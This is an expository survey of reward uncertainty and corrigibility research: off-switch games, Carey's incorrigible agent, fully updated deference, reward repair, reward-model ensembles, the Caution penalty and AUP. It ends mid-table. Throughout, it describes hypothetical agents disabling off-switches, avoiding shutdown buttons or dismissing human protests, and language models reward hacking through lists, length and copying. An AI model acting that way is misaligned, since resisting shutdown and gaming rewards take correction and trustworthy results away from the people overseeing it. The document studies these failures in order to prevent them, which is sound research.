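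Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler alone to preschool. It would be irresponsible to show the toddler a big red off switch, because the car has a better idea of what it should do. A robot that is certain of its reward treats every adult like that toddler, because obeying a supervisor can't increase the reward it expects, and lowers it if the supervisor makes mistakes.

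A designer might try to ensure that the robot obeys by making it more uncertain than its evidence warrants. In the paper's calculations, extra uncertainty strengthened the incentive to wait, but beyond a certain point the robot produced less value for its users. The loss was larger when the robot had more actions to choose from.

### When the robot's beliefs are wrong

The robot waits only because it believes the owner's decision carries information about the reward. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows how a programming error can remove that belief. In CIRL (cooperative inverse reinforcement learning) models, an agent tries to maximize a person's reward without knowing what that reward is.

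In Carey's game, the agent can take 1 point or choose a plan whose true value is 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability and only the person knows which. In 10 percent of cases, a sign error gives the agent the formula 2 + 52θ instead. The faulty agent believes the plan is worth at least 2 whatever θ is, so no instruction can change its choice. The person loses 50 points in the 5 percent of cases where the error coincides with θ = 1. This takes 2.5 off her average result, and since no outcome is worth more than 2, she loses on average however she plays. Adding a shutdown button doesn't help, because the faulty agent has no reason to obey it.

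If the designer hard-codes the agent to obey the button, the person's expected gain is positive again, at 0.9 points. But the agent may find a route on which nobody can press the button. Carey considers rewarding the agent for shutting down. If this reward is large, the agent shuts down even when its original reward function is correct. If it equals what the agent would otherwise have received, any tiny benefit from avoiding the button is enough to make the agent avoid it. He concludes that designers need a small, verified shutdown module that works even when the rest of the system contains serious errors.

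A defender of deference can reply that Carey's agent gives the correct formula zero probability. If it gave that formula 5 percent, and people ordered a shutdown by mistake less than 1 percent of the time, a shutdown order would raise the probability of the 50-point loss above 70 percent, and the agent would obey. Carey answers that such uncertainty protects only against errors the agent can represent. To be safe in general, the agent would have to be uncertain about everything that could matter, and no computer can do the necessary calculations. Real systems use approximations, which can contain their own errors.

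### When there is nothing left to learn

In the off-switch game, the person's decision is the robot's only source of information about the reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that with another source, the robot might disable its switch, learn from that source and then decide for itself. Suppose the delivery robot could identify the plants from the owner's gardening receipts. Disabling the switch and reading the receipts would be worth 9, the same as asking her. If she sometimes made mistakes, it would be worth more than asking her.

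Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI calls the general problem "fully updated deference". An agent has a reason to defer to people while it can learn from them, but that reason disappears once it has learned all it expects to learn. An agent that foresees this point may resist being switched off even before reaching it.

This does no harm if one of the agent's candidate rewards is correct, because the agent then ends up doing what people want. It is dangerous if all of them are wrong. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes a hypothetical agent that is certain people want a universe full of paperclips and is unsure only about the colour. It asks for their favourite colour and then treats any protest as irrelevant.

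The essay also includes an exchange between Yudkowsky and Stuart Russell, one of the researchers behind the off-switch game. Russell replies that an agent could become certain of such a bad goal only if its designer had given every better goal a probability of zero. He adds that people may object even to the agent continuing to observe, for example if it is blocking a railway line, so an uncertain agent should ask permission to observe unless observing is guaranteed to be harmless. He also says that if the agent's final goal captured 99.9 percent of the attainable value, people would probably still be far better off than they would be through their own efforts.

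Yudkowsky answers that an agent stops exploring when it expects no more useful evidence, which can happen long before it is certain. He also thinks any learning rule people currently know how to state would settle on a goal far from human values.

*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) supports the point about evidence by proving that if an action is the best one under two different goals, seeing someone take it cannot make an observer certain which goal she has. An owner who walks around the flower bed may be protecting her flowers or keeping her shoes clean. If walking around is the only best action under either goal, a robot that assigned the two goals equal probability before watching her will still do so afterwards.

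Astral Codex Ten argues that the main question is whether an agent can end up with a wrong model of human values that nobody can correct. Carey's objection depends on much the same question. Uncertainty gives good protection when a robot can learn about the plants only by asking and its candidates include the owner's real wishes, but much less when an agent can learn about people without their cooperation and has left their real wishes out of its candidates.

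### Repairing a written reward

People can also correct a reward when the agent does not represent any uncertainty about it. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) keep the designer's proxy reward and train a network to add a correction to it. In each round, they train an agent on the current reward and pair some of its runs with runs of a reference policy. A person picks the better run in each pair, and they update the correction to fit these choices.

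Many corrections would fit the same choices, so the method favours small ones that lower rewards. If the original proxy ranks a pair of runs correctly, the method discourages changing either run's reward. If the proxy ranks them wrongly, the method discourages raising the better run's reward, so the correction tends to lower the worse run's reward instead. The researchers chose this rule because most known cases of reward hacking involve behaviour that earns too much reward. In CoastRunners, for example, the correction would mainly lower the reward for circling in the lagoon.

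They give a simple example of how quickly this can work. Suppose the proxy gives its highest score to a bad option and its second-highest to the best one. One comparison with a slightly better reference option demotes the bad option, and the agent then chooses the best. With n options, comparing at random would take n/2 comparisons on average to do the same.

The experiments covered the traffic, epidemic, insulin and tomato tasks. Each round compared every recorded run of the agent with every recorded run of the reference policy. The tomato and traffic tasks had 19 runs of each, giving 361 comparisons per round. The insulin task used 1,521 comparisons and the epidemic task 6,241. A program, rather than people, generated the answers from the true reward, with some random errors. At a minute per comparison, a person would need about 104 hours for one round of the epidemic task.

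After two rounds, reward repair did much better than every rival method in three of the tasks. In traffic, it matched a method that learns a reward from comparisons alone. The researchers later ran more trials, nine per method in total, against four rivals that also learned from comparisons. In every task except traffic, reward repair beat each rival by a statistically significant margin in at least one round, and no rival significantly beat it once feedback had begun. It also outperformed agents that optimized the uncorrected proxy under a divergence penalty, even though the researchers had used the true reward to choose that penalty.

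The tomato task shows why some of the competing methods struggled. After 1,800 comparisons, the method that learned a reward from scratch had learned that good runs visit many tomatoes. It therefore rewarded every visit, including repeat visits, and the agent stayed beside a single plant. Another method corrected the proxy but compared the agent's runs only with one another. Those runs all headed for the sprinkler, so the method learned nothing about the tomatoes elsewhere. Adding runs from a reference policy provides the missing information. The reference policy need not be good, since an untrained, randomly initialized one worked about as well, whereas an agent that must stay close to its reference policy needs a good one.

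Because repair favours lowering rewards, it might fail when the proxy is too pessimistic, meaning that the proxy gives good behaviour too little reward. The researchers tested this by giving the tomato robot a negative reward for visiting three of the nine tomatoes. Repair still came close to the best possible result and outperformed the other methods of correcting a proxy, but it needed more comparisons than before. In the traffic test, they removed the reward for speed, and a single round of repair fixed the problem. The epidemic test is less convincing because its proxy was too optimistic by the paper's own definition. It made the penalty for critical cases 20 times smaller, which can only raise the reward.

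Repair can also stop too early, because once the agent outperforms the reference policy, the comparisons agree with the proxy and prompt no further changes, even if the proxy still undervalues a better option. With a random network in place of the proxy, the method did not get close to the best result in the tomato task. It also did worse there when the noise in the answers doubled, so that a pair previously judged correctly 90 percent of the time was judged correctly only 75 percent of the time. In the insulin task, training on the repaired reward for much longer than during the repair eventually made the policy worse.

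The greatest practical limit of correcting the reward is that the agent has to behave badly before anyone can compare the bad run with a better one. This is acceptable in a simulator, but a government could not test a faulty lockdown policy on its population to correct the reward afterwards.

### Using regret to choose the question

In other methods, the agent asks about the reward before it acts. *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (Regan and Boutilier, 2012) starts with upper and lower bounds on the reward for each action in each state. The agent finds the policy with the smallest maximum regret over all rewards within those bounds. It then asks a yes-or-no question, such as whether a certain reward is at least 5, and each answer tightens one bound. Because the agent can ask about any state, it doesn't have to visit a dangerous one to learn about its reward.

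Suppose the delivery robot knows only that the shortcut is worth between −20 and 10 and the path between −1 and 6, while staying put is worth 0. If it must commit to one option, staying put minimizes its maximum regret, which is 10 because the shortcut could be worth that much. The robot can then compare possible questions by how much each would lower its maximum regret.

| Question | Maximum regret if yes | Maximum regret if no |
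|---|---|---|
| Is the path worth at least 0? | 10 | 10 |
| Is the shortcut worth at least 0? | 6 (take the shortcut) | 1 (take the path) |

The robot is uncertain about both the path and the shortcut, but asking about the path is useless. Asking about the shortcut changes what the robot does and lowers its maximum regret whichever answer it gets.

Regan and Boutilier prefer regret to maximin because maximin tends to produce overly conservative policies. The designer can also use maximum regret to decide when to stop asking questions. If the maximum regret is 1, no further answer could reveal a policy more than 1 point better than the current one. In their experiments, the agent found optimal or nearly optimal policies while much of the reward remained imprecise.

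The method takes a lot of computation because the adversary in the regret calculation has to choose one consistent reward for the whole task. Regan and Boutilier therefore also use a faster approximation to select questions. A harder problem is that people may not be able to answer the questions correctly. Someone may rate a state highly because it leads to other good states, when the question is only about the immediate reward. The method does not correct for this confusion, so even a careful answer could rule out the true reward.

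### Handing over to a mentor

When an agent cannot tell which question to ask, it can let someone else act. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe an agent that combines worst-case planning with a mentor, either a person or a policy that people already trust. The agent considers many world-models, each predicting the observations and rewards that will follow its actions. It adds models to a set, starting with the most probable, until their total probability exceeds a chosen threshold, such as 95 percent. It then plans for the worst model in the set. The delivery robot, which gives prize flowers a probability of 0.1, would keep that possibility at a threshold of 95 percent and drop it at 85 percent.

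At each step, the agent also estimates how well the mentor would do. It picks one world-model and one model of the mentor at random, according to their probabilities, and calculates the mentor's expected reward. If this exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random margin, the mentor chooses the next action. The mentor also takes over whenever the agent's worst-case value is zero, the lowest possible, meaning that every plan could be worthless in at least one world the agent is considering.

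Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor, and that the probability of its handing control to the mentor falls towards zero. They also prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will, with high probability, never be the first to cause an event of a given kind. One possible world-model matches reality until the event first happens and predicts zero reward ever after. Until then, no observation can count against this model, so the agent keeps it among the possibilities and avoids the event, even if the designer never thought of it.

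This partly answers the worry about fully updated deference. The agent stops asking for help, but it remains cautious about unprecedented events for its whole lifetime. For example, if nobody has ever disabled its off switch, the agent will probably never disable it either, provided the guarantee covers events of that kind.

Unlike the owner in the off-switch game, who has to judge the robot's plan, Cohen and Hutter's mentor only has to act sensibly. They point out that a supervisor may not recognize that a complicated series of actions leads to disaster, even if she would never take those actions herself.

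The guarantees hold only if the true world is among the agent's world-models. A set of models broad enough to make this likely is far too large for exact calculation, so engineers could at best approximate the agent. The protection also ends once an event has a precedent. If the mentor drives through the flower bed even once, the agent is no longer guaranteed not to do the same.

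## Do the candidate rewards include the designer's actual mistake?

Like Cohen and Hutter's agent, an agent that averages over candidate rewards or plans for the worst case among them guards only against possibilities it represents, because it judges a policy by its value under each candidate. If every candidate gives a harmful action a high reward, the agent will take that action, however cautiously it combines the candidates. The Lavaland robot avoided lava because some of its candidates penalized lava, and Armstrong's agent with 1,005 variables had a complete list of what people might value.

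### A reward missing from the garden

Suppose the delivery robot's owner has just sown rare moss along the garden path. Under her true reward, C, taking the path is worth −30. The plants in the bed are weeds, so the shortcut is worth +10, and staying put is worth 0 as before. The robot still considers only rewards A and B. The last column below shows what it would do if it also considered C and assigned it a probability of 5 percent.

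| Rule | Choice with A and B | True value under C | Choice with A, B and C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | Shortcut | +10 | Shortcut |
| Maximin | Staying put | 0 | Staying put |
| CVaR, worst 20% | Path | −30 | Staying put |
| Minimax regret | Path | −30 | Staying put |

CVaR and minimax regret, which looked like sensible compromises in the original example, send the robot over the moss. Averaging and maximin avoid it by luck. If the missing reward had instead given −30 for staying put, because the parcel held medicine that somebody needed that day, maximin would have done worst. Any option can be the worst under some missing reward, so no way of combining A and B is safe against every omission.

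Adding C to the set helps even if the estimate of its probability is very rough. The CVaR robot abandons the path once C's probability exceeds about 1.4 percent, and the minimax-regret robot abandons it whatever C's probability is. For these two rules, leaving C out is a much worse mistake than misjudging its probability.

### Demski's objection

In *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, Demski argues that Bayesian methods often need realizability, the assumption that at least one of the agent's hypotheses is true, to guarantee good results. He considers this unrealistic because the agent is a small part of the world and can't hold a complete model of it. If no hypothesis is true, the agent's beliefs may keep shifting indefinitely as evidence arrives.

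Even a true candidate may not be enough. Suppose each candidate scores policies from 0 to 1, and the true reward has probability w. The agent could choose the best policy for the true reward, which has an average score of at least w, so it never accepts a lower average. A policy that scores s under the true reward averages at most w × s + (1 − w). The agent's choice therefore satisfies

s ≥ (2w − 1) / w.

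The true score is at least 0.89 if w is 0.9, and at least 0.33 if w is 0.6. If w is 0.5 or below, there is no guarantee, and the agent may choose a policy with the lowest possible true score because it scores so highly under the other candidates.

Demski argues that an uncertain agent may not compromise between candidate rewards, because a candidate's probability sets the rate at which the agent trades it against the others and does not reserve a share of resources for it. He imagines an agent that gives equal probability to paperclips and staples being the goal. If a paperclip and a staple take the same amount of metal, and a hybrid object would count as both, the agent makes hybrids only if each hybrid takes less than twice that amount. Otherwise, putting all the metal into one product is at least as good as any other plan, so the agent may ignore the other goal completely.

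Demski accepts that real candidates should agree more than rewards for paperclips and staples do, because they all have to fit the same evidence about what people want. But that evidence mostly concerns familiar plans. The candidates disagree more about unfamiliar plans, and there are many more of those to search. A powerful agent may therefore find a plan that scores far above any familiar one under most candidates but terribly under the true reward, because the candidates that give it a low score are, in his words, "out-voted".

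He has more hope for calibrated learning, in which an agent corrects its estimates from the record of how its past estimates turned out. If options with estimates above 0.99 have been worth 0.5 on average, the agent lowers all such estimates, whether or not any of its hypotheses explains the error. This deals with regressional Goodhart, but it works poorly for extreme scores that the agent has rarely seen. It also requires someone to find out what the earlier options were really worth.

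### Armstrong's replies

Armstrong agreed that the argument for averaging needs realizability, but replied that his own research guarantees it by definition. He specifies a process that turns observations of people into a reward, and defines the correct reward as whatever that process produces. The set of candidates must then contain every reward the process could produce. Demski answered that such a set may be too large to use, and that people do not exactly have a reward function for the process to find. The designer can also still make a mistake in choosing the process, and the wrong process would produce the wrong reward.

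Armstrong's second reply is that the designer doesn't have to foresee every problem, because the agent only needs preferences that let it recognize a problem when it meets one. In the garden example, a general rule against damaging anything the owner has recently planted would protect the moss, even though nobody had mentioned it.

His third reply is that the threshold of one half applies only if the true reward is roughly proportional to the resources the agent devotes to it. If value is fragile, losing a key ingredient destroys so much of it that even a candidate with a low probability can lead the agent to protect that ingredient. Suppose the true reward rises evenly from 0 to 1 as the agent spends the first 5 percent of its resources on the ingredient, while the other candidates gain evenly from everything spent elsewhere. The agent then secures the ingredient whenever the true reward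 has a probability above about 4.8 percent. Demski agreed that a further assumption was needed but was unsure that it should be about resources.

This reply weakens the second part of Demski's objection much more than the first, because fragility multiplies a candidate's influence only if the candidate is in the set. Armstrong later accepted this limit, writing in *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart* that the problem "will always remain if we miss some of the key variables".

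One reader of Demski's essay proposed a weaker condition than realizability. The true reward can be missing from the candidates as long as every plan that is unacceptable under it is also unacceptable under at least one candidate. A robot whose candidate rewards don't mention moss would still avoid the path if one of them strongly penalized wheel marks there. This condition is easier to meet, but it suits worst-case planning better than averaging, because a maximin agent rejects a plan that is unacceptable under any one candidate, while an averaging agent may accept it if the other candidates rate it highly.

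### Why a designer cannot include everything

The same reader suggested that an agent could add to its own set of candidate rewards. Before carrying out an unusual plan, it would try to invent a reward that fits all the evidence so far and under which the plan would be a disaster. If it succeeded, it would stop and ask. But without some limit on which rewards count as plausible, the agent can invent such a reward for any plan.

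Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) prove a theorem about this difficulty in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*. In their model, the reward an agent observes in a state may differ from the true reward there. For example, standing in the shower short-circuits a household robot's sensor, which then gives the maximum reading. The robot might bake cakes instead, but as far as it can tell, the reading for cakes could be the faulty one.

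Suppose that true rewards lie between 0 and 1, and that any true reward function and any pattern of sensor errors is possible. For every world there is then a mirror world in which a state worth r is worth 1 − r, and different sensor errors produce the same readings. An agent can't distinguish the two, so it behaves identically in both, and over t steps its true returns in the two worlds add up to t. Let M and m be the highest and lowest possible returns in the first world, and G the agent's own. In the mirror world, the best possible return is t − m and the agent gets t − G. Its regrets in the two worlds therefore add up to

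(M − G) + [(t − m) − (t − G)] = M − m.

At least one of these regrets is at least half of M − m. Since M − m is the regret of the worst possible policy in the first world, no agent can reduce its worst-case regret below half that of the worst policy. A designer who includes every conceivable reward therefore gets almost no protection. She has to exclude some rewards for the set to be useful, and she may exclude the true one.

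Ruling out some possible worlds with modest assumptions is not enough either. Everitt and colleagues assume that the sensor is wrong in at most two states, that the agent can move freely and stay wherever it likes, and that most states have a fairly high true reward. They then construct worlds that meet these assumptions in which a Bayesian agent that maximizes expected true reward still does almost as badly as possible. With ten states where errors could occur, its regret can approach 0.9 per step. After exploring, the agent settles in the state that looks best, but in one possible world that produces the same readings, that state has the lowest true reward.

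This agent's candidates include the true world, so it fails because it lacks evidence. A defender of averaging can fairly reply that the worst world may be very improbable, and that the theorem does not establish how well the agent does on average.

The agent can avoid this problem if it can learn about a state's reward without being in that state. For example, a person might tell the robot about the shower while it is in the kitchen. If the agent receives false information in at most q states, it can learn a state's true reward from one other state known to be reliable, or by majority vote across more than 2q states, so three are enough when q is 1.

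The vote works because a faulty sensor corrupts only the information the robot receives in one place. If people make the same misjudgement wherever the robot asks them, every vote is wrong. Everitt and colleagues say that handling such human errors probably requires different assumptions.

### Misreading what people do

Many agents infer their candidate rewards by watching people, as BROIL does with demonstrations. To do this, they need a behavioural model, an assumption about how a person's reward leads to her actions. A common one is that she usually chooses the best action but sometimes makes random mistakes. If the model is wrong, the evidence an agent collects can lead it to rule out the true reward.

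In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) calculate how large the resulting errors can be. They measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0, where both rank all policies identically, to 1, where they rank them in opposite orders. For the standard models, they prove that an arbitrarily small error in either the assumed discount rate γ or the assumed effects of actions on the environment can produce a distance of at least 0.5. The discount rate is the weight a person gives to a reward one step later, compared with the same reward now.

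Potential-based shaping rewards, which leave the best policy unchanged, explain why. With a discount rate γ₁, such a reward is γ₁Φ(s′) − Φ(s) for every move from a state s to a state s′, where Φ can be any function. Behaviour therefore can't reveal whether the reward contains such a term. But if the true rate is γ₂, the same term equals

[γ₂Φ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (γ₁ − γ₂) × Φ(s′).

The bracketed term is harmless at the true rate, but the remaining term gives the agent an extra reward for reaching s′. If γ₁ is 0.99, γ₂ is 0.98 and Φ(s′) is 1,000, the agent gains a spurious 10 points each time it reaches s′.

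Small errors in the observed behaviour can be just as misleading. Someone who barely cares which of two routes she takes will choose almost at random, so a slight error in recording her choices can reverse the preference that the agent infers. The measure exaggerates the harm here because it ignores how strong her preferences are. Misjudging how randomly a person acts, by contrast, is harmless under the usual model of noisy choice, because it only rescales the inferred reward.

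These results show what can go wrong, and typical errors may be smaller. An algorithm that prefers simple rewards would be unlikely to choose one with a hidden term of 1,000. Skalse and Abate suggest restricting the set of rewards to rule out such cases, but note that the set must still contain the true reward.

A longer paper by Skalse and Abate (2024), *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explains that no behavioural model is likely to be exact, because a complete one would answer many of the main questions of psychology and cognitive science. Standard models assume, for instance, that people discount the future at a constant rate and are indifferent to risk, but experiments contradict both assumptions. The paper also cites a 2021 study by Chan and colleagues, who found that a wrong model can cause large errors in practice but that improving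 the model reduces them. This finding is more encouraging than the theorems because it suggests that a better model is worth having even if it is imperfect.

An agent's uncertainty may not reveal that its candidate rewards omit the designer's actual mistake. As demonstrations accumulate, its probabilities concentrate on the rewards that best fit the assumed model. If the model is wrong, these rewards may all be wrong in the same direction. CVaR over the worst 5 percent of such a set then accounts only for the small differences among those rewards.

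### Reward models with the same blind spots

A reward-model ensemble gives a more direct test, because researchers can check whether its members disagree about the answers that cause trouble. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) was the first systematic study of ensembles against over-optimization in language models. It followed Gao and colleagues' design, with a gold model of 7 billion parameters. Each ensemble had five reward models, usually of 44 million parameters, trained on the same data. The members differed only in the random starting values of their final layer and the order of their training data. In some experiments, the researchers reversed 25 percent of the labels to imitate disagreement between human judges.

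With best-of-n sampling, the ensembles raised the final gold score by about 30 percent over single reward models when the labels were clean, and by up to about 75 percent when they were noisy. Using the ensemble's minimum or variance-penalized score did not lead to over-optimization, even at n = 12,500, but using the plain mean did when the labels were noisy. In reinforcement learning, the two cautious rules reduced over-optimization but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty of 0.01 eliminated it without notably lowering performance, whereas a single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, which lowered performance considerably.

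Coste and colleagues state that, for the minimum to work, at least one ensemble member must not overestimate the answer's reward. Their results suggest that this held often enough in their set-up, but another network supplied every label. If trained on human preferences, all five members might make the same error.

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested this with human preference data. They pretrained five language models at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, which set the starting weights and the sample of text. They then fine-tuned each model five times with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. This let them compare ensembles whose members were pretrained separately with ensembles whose members shared a pretrained model and differed only in fine-tuning.

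The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data, but they disagreed much more on outputs optimized to score well. When two models with separate pretraining each selected the best of 16 answers, they chose different answers more than half the time on two of the three tasks. Models that shared pretraining with the selecting model scored its selections higher than other models did, and this gap persisted at larger model sizes.

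Separate pretraining also gave better results. In one test, the researchers used the largest reward models to select summaries of Reddit posts, and a bigger model compared these with summaries from the policy before optimization. The summaries selected by a single reward model won 85.3 percent of comparisons on average. Those selected by an ensemble with shared pretraining won 87.3 percent, and those selected by one with separate pretraining won 90 percent. Both ensembles used the mean score. Unlike Coste and colleagues, the researchers found that using the minimum score generally did slightly worse than other ways of combining scores, though it did slightly better with smaller models on the summaries.

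In reinforcement learning, several kinds of reward hacking remained even when the ensemble's reward models were pretrained separately. In the preference data for a helpful assistant, about 8 percent of answers were lists, with no clear difference between preferred and rejected answers. After training against the ensemble, about 50 percent of the assistant's answers were lists. Summaries became twice as long and copied longer passages from the original posts. When the reward was for factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers. Training against the individual reward models produced the same changes, so there was no disagreement among them to reveal the problem.

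Eisenstein and colleagues' explanation is that ensemble members usually disagree about borderline cases, where small changes in training alter the result. Far from the training data, the members may all extrapolate in the same wrong direction. Shared pretraining makes this more likely because the members start with the same internal features. If those features make length an easy substitute for quality, every member can learn to reward length. Pretraining with separate seeds reduces this overlap, but the five pretrained models still had the same architecture and learned from the same kind of text.

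The minimum can then be too high. Suppose five reward models give a padded list scores between 2.0 and 2.4, and give a plainer but better answer scores between 1.0 and 1.8. The list has the higher mean, the higher minimum and the smaller variance, so no amount of pessimism about these five models would favour the better answer. Hahami and colleagues' adjustable formula also ranks the list higher, because it always gives a score between an answer's minimum and its mean.

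The evaluation can also fail to detect the errors that the reward models share. Eisenstein and colleagues evaluated the answers with a larger model trained on the same preference data as the reward models. When they used another language model that had not been trained on this data, they found more reward hacking.

To save computation, researchers have since moved towards ensembles whose members share more of the same network. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) puts three small output layers on a single reward model, which takes much less computation than training three models. This reduced over-optimization compared with one reward model, but the gold model came from the same OPT family of language models as the proxy, so the test could easily miss errors common to the family. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes other approaches, including ensembles of small add-ons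 to one network, which did better against reward hacking than separate output layers, and averaging the parameters of reward models trained under different conditions. All of these save computation, but members that share a network also have fewer ways to be wrong independently.

### Penalizing unfamiliar answers

A designer can also look for a warning that doesn't depend on disagreement. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, lower an answer's score if it looks unlike typical answers. Their method, Caution, trains a small network, the predictor, to reproduce the internal features that a reward model computes for ordinary answers. The predictor becomes accurate on answers of this kind and stays inaccurate on others. The adjusted score is

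r(x, y) − λ × (prediction error for y),

where r is the reward model's score and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Researchers had long used the same kind of error in reverse, to reward agents for exploring unfamiliar places. Training the predictor requires no human labels, only prompts and the language model's own answers.

Yu and colleagues tested Caution with best-of-n sampling from a 3-billion-parameter language model. They trained the predictor only on answers to GSM8K, a set of school math problems, but also applied it to the harder problems in MATH-500 and the varied reasoning tasks in BIG-Bench Hard. The table gives the percentage of correct answers at the best value of n, followed by the percentage at n = 512.

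| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 79.3, then 71.5 | 11.5, then 8.5 | 17.3, then 1.7 |
| Penalty alone | 81.3, then 80.3 | 13.6, then 11.9 | 22.9, then 22.1 |
| Reward model and penalty | 82.6, then 81.1 | 12.3, then 10.1 | 18.5, then 11.0 |

On GSM8K, combining the penalty with the reward model worked best and nearly eliminated the decline at high n. On the other two sets, the penalty worked better alone. Picking the most familiar-looking answer produced correct answers far more often on BIG-Bench Hard than using the reward model did. Adding the penalty to a very bad reward limited the damage, but ignoring that reward would have been better.

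One pair of examples suggests that the penalty may respond to an answer's format. The reward model ranked a long, wrong answer first out of 1,000, and the penalty moved it to 996th. The penalty moved a short, correct answer to another question from 976th to first. Only the correct answer ended in the format the prompt required, and Yu and colleagues think this is probably why the predictor found the wrong one unfamiliar. The penalty might therefore miss a wrong answer in the right format.

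At the same penalty strength, accuracy at n = 512 was 81.0 percent when the predictor had to reproduce the reward model's features and 74.9 percent when it had to reproduce the output of a random network. More accurate predictors also did slightly worse than simpler ones, apparently because they could reproduce the features of unfamiliar answers too. The penalty therefore depends on the reward model's features, and may miss a fault that those features don't reflect.

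The supporting theory models each answer as a list of normally distributed numbers. The proxy and the true reward agree exactly on the familiar part of the list, and the unfamiliar part affects only the proxy. Let ρ be the spread of the proxy's unfamiliar part divided by the spread of the true reward. Ordinary best-of-n achieves a fraction 1 / √(1 + ρ²) of the best available true reward, or 71 percent when ρ is 1, no matter how large n is. With a suitable penalty, the shortfall stays below a fixed amount while the best available reward grows with n, so the fraction approaches 100 percent.

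In this model, ordinary best-of-n improves steadily as n grows, though more slowly than it could. The theory describes regressional Goodhart but does not reproduce the collapse in the experiments. It also assumes there is no error in the familiar part. Yu and colleagues call it a simplified setting meant to build intuition.

That assumption matters for the lists in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiment, because each list is an ordinary answer and only the share of lists became unusual. A penalty calculated separately for each answer would do little to discourage them. A divergence penalty responds to frequencies, but weakly in this case. If the reference policy used lists 8 percent of the time, raising that to 50 percent would by itself add only about 0.61 to the KL divergence, slightly less than choosing the best of four answers would.

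### Testing with a known omission

Most of these experiments can't show how often a candidate set misses the real mistake, because nobody knew in advance what the mistake would be. Researchers could find out by planting an error and keeping it out of some or all of the candidates. For example, they could train five reward models, alter the labels for some of them to favour lists, and judge the results by a reward that ignores format. Using the minimum score should work as long as one unaltered model scores lists accurately, and fail when all five share the error. Using the mean score should give worse results with each altered model. Caution's result should depend more on how common lists were among the answers used to train its predictor.

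In two earlier experiments that come close to this, a method lost much of its protection when its candidate rewards could not express the designer's actual mistake. Liu and colleagues' Linear Max-Min lost its guaranteed gains when its adversary could use the feature that the designer had left out. Inverse reward design did much worse in Lavaland when a classifier hid most of the evidence that lava was new.

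A planted error shows what happens when designers omit a reward from the candidate set, but not how often they do so. To measure that, one team could hide errors in the rewards for a range of tasks, and a second team could build candidate sets by its usual methods without knowing the errors. If the second team's sets nearly always contained a candidate that gave the resulting behaviour a low score, Demski's worry about missing rewards would matter less in practice, and the main disagreement would be about how to combine the candidates. If the sets often contained no such candidate, neither better probabilities nor a more pessimistic rule would be enough.

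## What should the cautious agent fall back on?

A worst-case agent needs a zero point as well as a set of candidate rewards. A candidate reward determines only how much better one option is than another, so a designer can add the same number to every option's value under one candidate without changing which option is best under it. In the delivery robot's original table, staying put was the zero point. The next table shows the same rewards with each of the three options as the zero point in turn, giving the value under reward A (weeds) and then under reward B (prize flowers).

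| Option | Counted from staying put | Counted from the path | Counted from the shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | +10, −20 | +4, −19 | 0, 0 |
| Path | +6, −1 | 0, 0 | −4, +19 |
| Staying put | 0, 0 | −6, +1 | −10, +20 |
| Maximin choice | Staying put | Path | Shortcut |

Maximin picks whichever option is used as the zero point. That option scores zero under both rewards, so another option can have a higher worst case only if it scores above zero under both. The choice of zero point therefore determines what the robot does when the candidate rewards disagree. CVaR over the worst 20 percent also changes with the zero point, picking the path in the first two columns and the shortcut in the third. In all three columns, averaging picks the shortcut and minimax regret picks the path.

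Minimax regret avoids this problem because it measures each option against the best one available under each candidate. However, its choice depends on which options are available. If the robot had another option worth −100 under A and +10 under B, minimax regret would switch from the path to staying put, even though the robot would never choose the new option.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had to choose a zero point for inverse reward design, and compared three in preliminary tests:

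- **Initial state:** the robot's starting position is worth zero under every candidate, so the robot tends to stay there when the candidates disagree strongly.
- **Training behaviour:** the average feature totals from the training map are worth zero, so the robot tries to match what it would have done there.
- **Other routes:** each candidate's scores are shifted according to how much reward the possible routes offer under it, so the robot favours a route that compares well with the alternatives under every candidate.

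Using training behaviour as the baseline worked best. The researchers think this was because the test maps resembled the training maps, so the robot could usually find a route like one it had taken before. They expect the best baseline to vary with the situation, so the designer has to specify that too.

### Doing nothing as the default

Inaction is a natural default for a robot that might break something. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) built attainable utility preservation (AUP) on this default in *Conservative Agency*. They treat reward design as a process of writing a reward, watching the agent and then correcting the reward. A correction comes too late if the agent has already broken expensive factory equipment. Broken equipment hinders many goals besides the correct one, so an agent that preserves its ability to pursue a range of arbitrary goals may also preserve its ability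 to pursue the correct goal without knowing what it is.

The designer supplies a set of auxiliary rewards, which can be random. The agent then maximizes

R(s, a) − λ × Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅),

where R is the proxy reward, ∅ means doing nothing and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Qᵢ(s, a) is the best expected return the agent could still achieve under auxiliary reward i after taking action a in state s. The penalty counts gains in ability as well as losses. An agent that is about to be shut down can achieve far more under almost any reward if it disables its off-switch, and a penalty on losses alone would not discourage this.

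Turner and colleagues tested the method in five small grid worlds. In each, the agent could cause a side effect that its reward did not reflect: pushing a crate irreversibly into a corner, bumping into a person, disabling its off-switch, putting a rescued vase back on a conveyor belt, or blocking a pallet on its way to someone. The table compares several versions of the penalty.

| What the agent compares its action with | Side effects it caused |
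|---|---|
| Nothing (no penalty) | Crate, person, off-switch |
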